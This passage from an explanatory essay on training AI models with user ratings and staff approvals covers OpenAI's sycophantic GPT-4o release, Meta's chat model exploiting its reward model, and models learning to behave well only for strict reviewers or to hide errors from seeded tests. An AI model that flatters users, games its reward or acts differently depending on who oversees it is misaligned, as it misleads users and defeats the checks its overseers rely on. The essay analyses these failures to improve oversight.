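|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted user rating | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined score, 20% weight on ratings | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combined score, 40% weight on ratings | 0.68 | 0.72 |

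In this invented case, the honest answer scores higher until ratings make up a third of the score. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main reward and the users' tastes are the same. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and it describes its view of the ratings' role as an early assessment, so its account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up data alone caused the problem.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who talk to each model at length, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called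 "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that has learned to attract thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether the ratings come from better answers or from flattery. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they weren't based on the measure that training had tried to raise.

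The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

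OpenAI then committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The first change is the most useful because it gives a tester's objection some weight even when the A/B results are good.

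OpenAI also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that please people at first but disappoint them later. It may not help someone who enjoys the flattery for months, and the longer OpenAI waits to measure satisfaction, the harder it is to tell which answers caused it.

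### Why thumbs-up ratings mislead

Research from Meta suggests that the difficulty goes beyond one badly weighted update. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained smaller models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward for four reasons:

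- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up for a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, which favours long answers over questions.
- They often give it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
- Some kinds of conversation attract more positive ratings than others, so the predictor can score the topic and ignore the quality of the reply.
- The predictor can also rely too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

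Composer's reward encouraged too many questions, while thumbs-up ratings would discourage them. Neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

Paid raters don't remove the problem either. Meta trained its main reward model on the preferences of paid annotators, and the twelfth version of the chat model still learned to exploit it. The reward model scored this version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public product, an unusually high win rate, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%.

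Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. They still use the predicted ratings to help choose good replies as training examples, but no longer consider it safe to optimise the ratings directly. This is a sensible use of Goodhart's law, because when a score rises far more than usual, training may have exploited a weakness in it. However, Meta's final test measured engagement, so it shows that people used the characters more but not that they benefited.

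### Training on a company's own approvals

A company that doesn't build its own model may still end up training one on its staff's approvals. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would learn from how their developers work. Such a model could pick up a company's blind spots as well as its conventions. A customer should ask the supplier which employee actions count as approval and what else goes into the reward.

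The three invented reviewers who each checked 1,000 proposed actions show how much depends on who approves. Reviewer A approved everything, B stopped eight of the ten harmful actions, and C rejected 3% at random. If an approval earns 1 and a rejection 0, the average rewards are:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Harmful action | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
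| Difference | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

Only B's decisions train the model to avoid harm. If each reviewer handles a third of the actions, the average difference shrinks to 0.26. If the model can also detect who will review an action, perhaps from a name in the request, training gives it no incentive to avoid harmful actions when A or C is reviewing. The models in Williams and Carroll's experiment learned to make this kind of distinction.

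Even B's rejections are a noisy training signal. Of the 30 actions B rejected, 22 were harmless, so almost three-quarters of the rejections would discourage good work. Cursor can average out some of this noise because it has billions of tokens from each cycle, but it still needs large batches to see progress. An accounts department with 1,000 proposals a month has far less data. It would usually do better to have an analyst read the 30 rejections and fix the causes.

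If a company does train on its own records, it should prefer results it can verify. For a proposed credit, software can check whether the amount matches the invoice and the contract. A supervisor's correction, such as changing €400 to €340, is also useful because it gives the model a better answer, though someone should check a sample of the corrections first. An approval should count for much less unless the supervisor could see the relevant facts and seeded tests show that supervisors catch that type of error.

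Other measures should stay out of the reward so that the company can still use them to judge the result:

| Measure to keep out | What could happen if it became a reward |
|---|---|
| Active review time | The model learns to write proposals that people approve quickly, or ones that take longer to read |
| Catch rate in seeded tests | The model learns to make planted errors easy to spot while its own stay hidden |
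| Findings from random audits | The model learns what auditors look for, and the company loses its independent check |
| Complaints and appeals | The model learns to discourage people from complaining |

Complaints and reversed decisions are also among the best evidence of real harm, so excluding them from training loses useful information. A company can make up for some of this by having people investigate the cases and correct the system, or by training on some verified outcomes and reserving a random share for evaluation. The reserved cases must stay separate in every later round. If developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on them, they are optimising for those cases too, though more slowly.

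The company should also wait for results from the slowest measure it relies on before retraining again. If suppliers usually take a month to dispute a wrong credit, the company can't judge a new version of the accounts agent by its dispute rate after five hours. It could give the new version a small, random share of the work for a month, compare its disputes and audit findings with those of the old version, and only then let it handle the rest.
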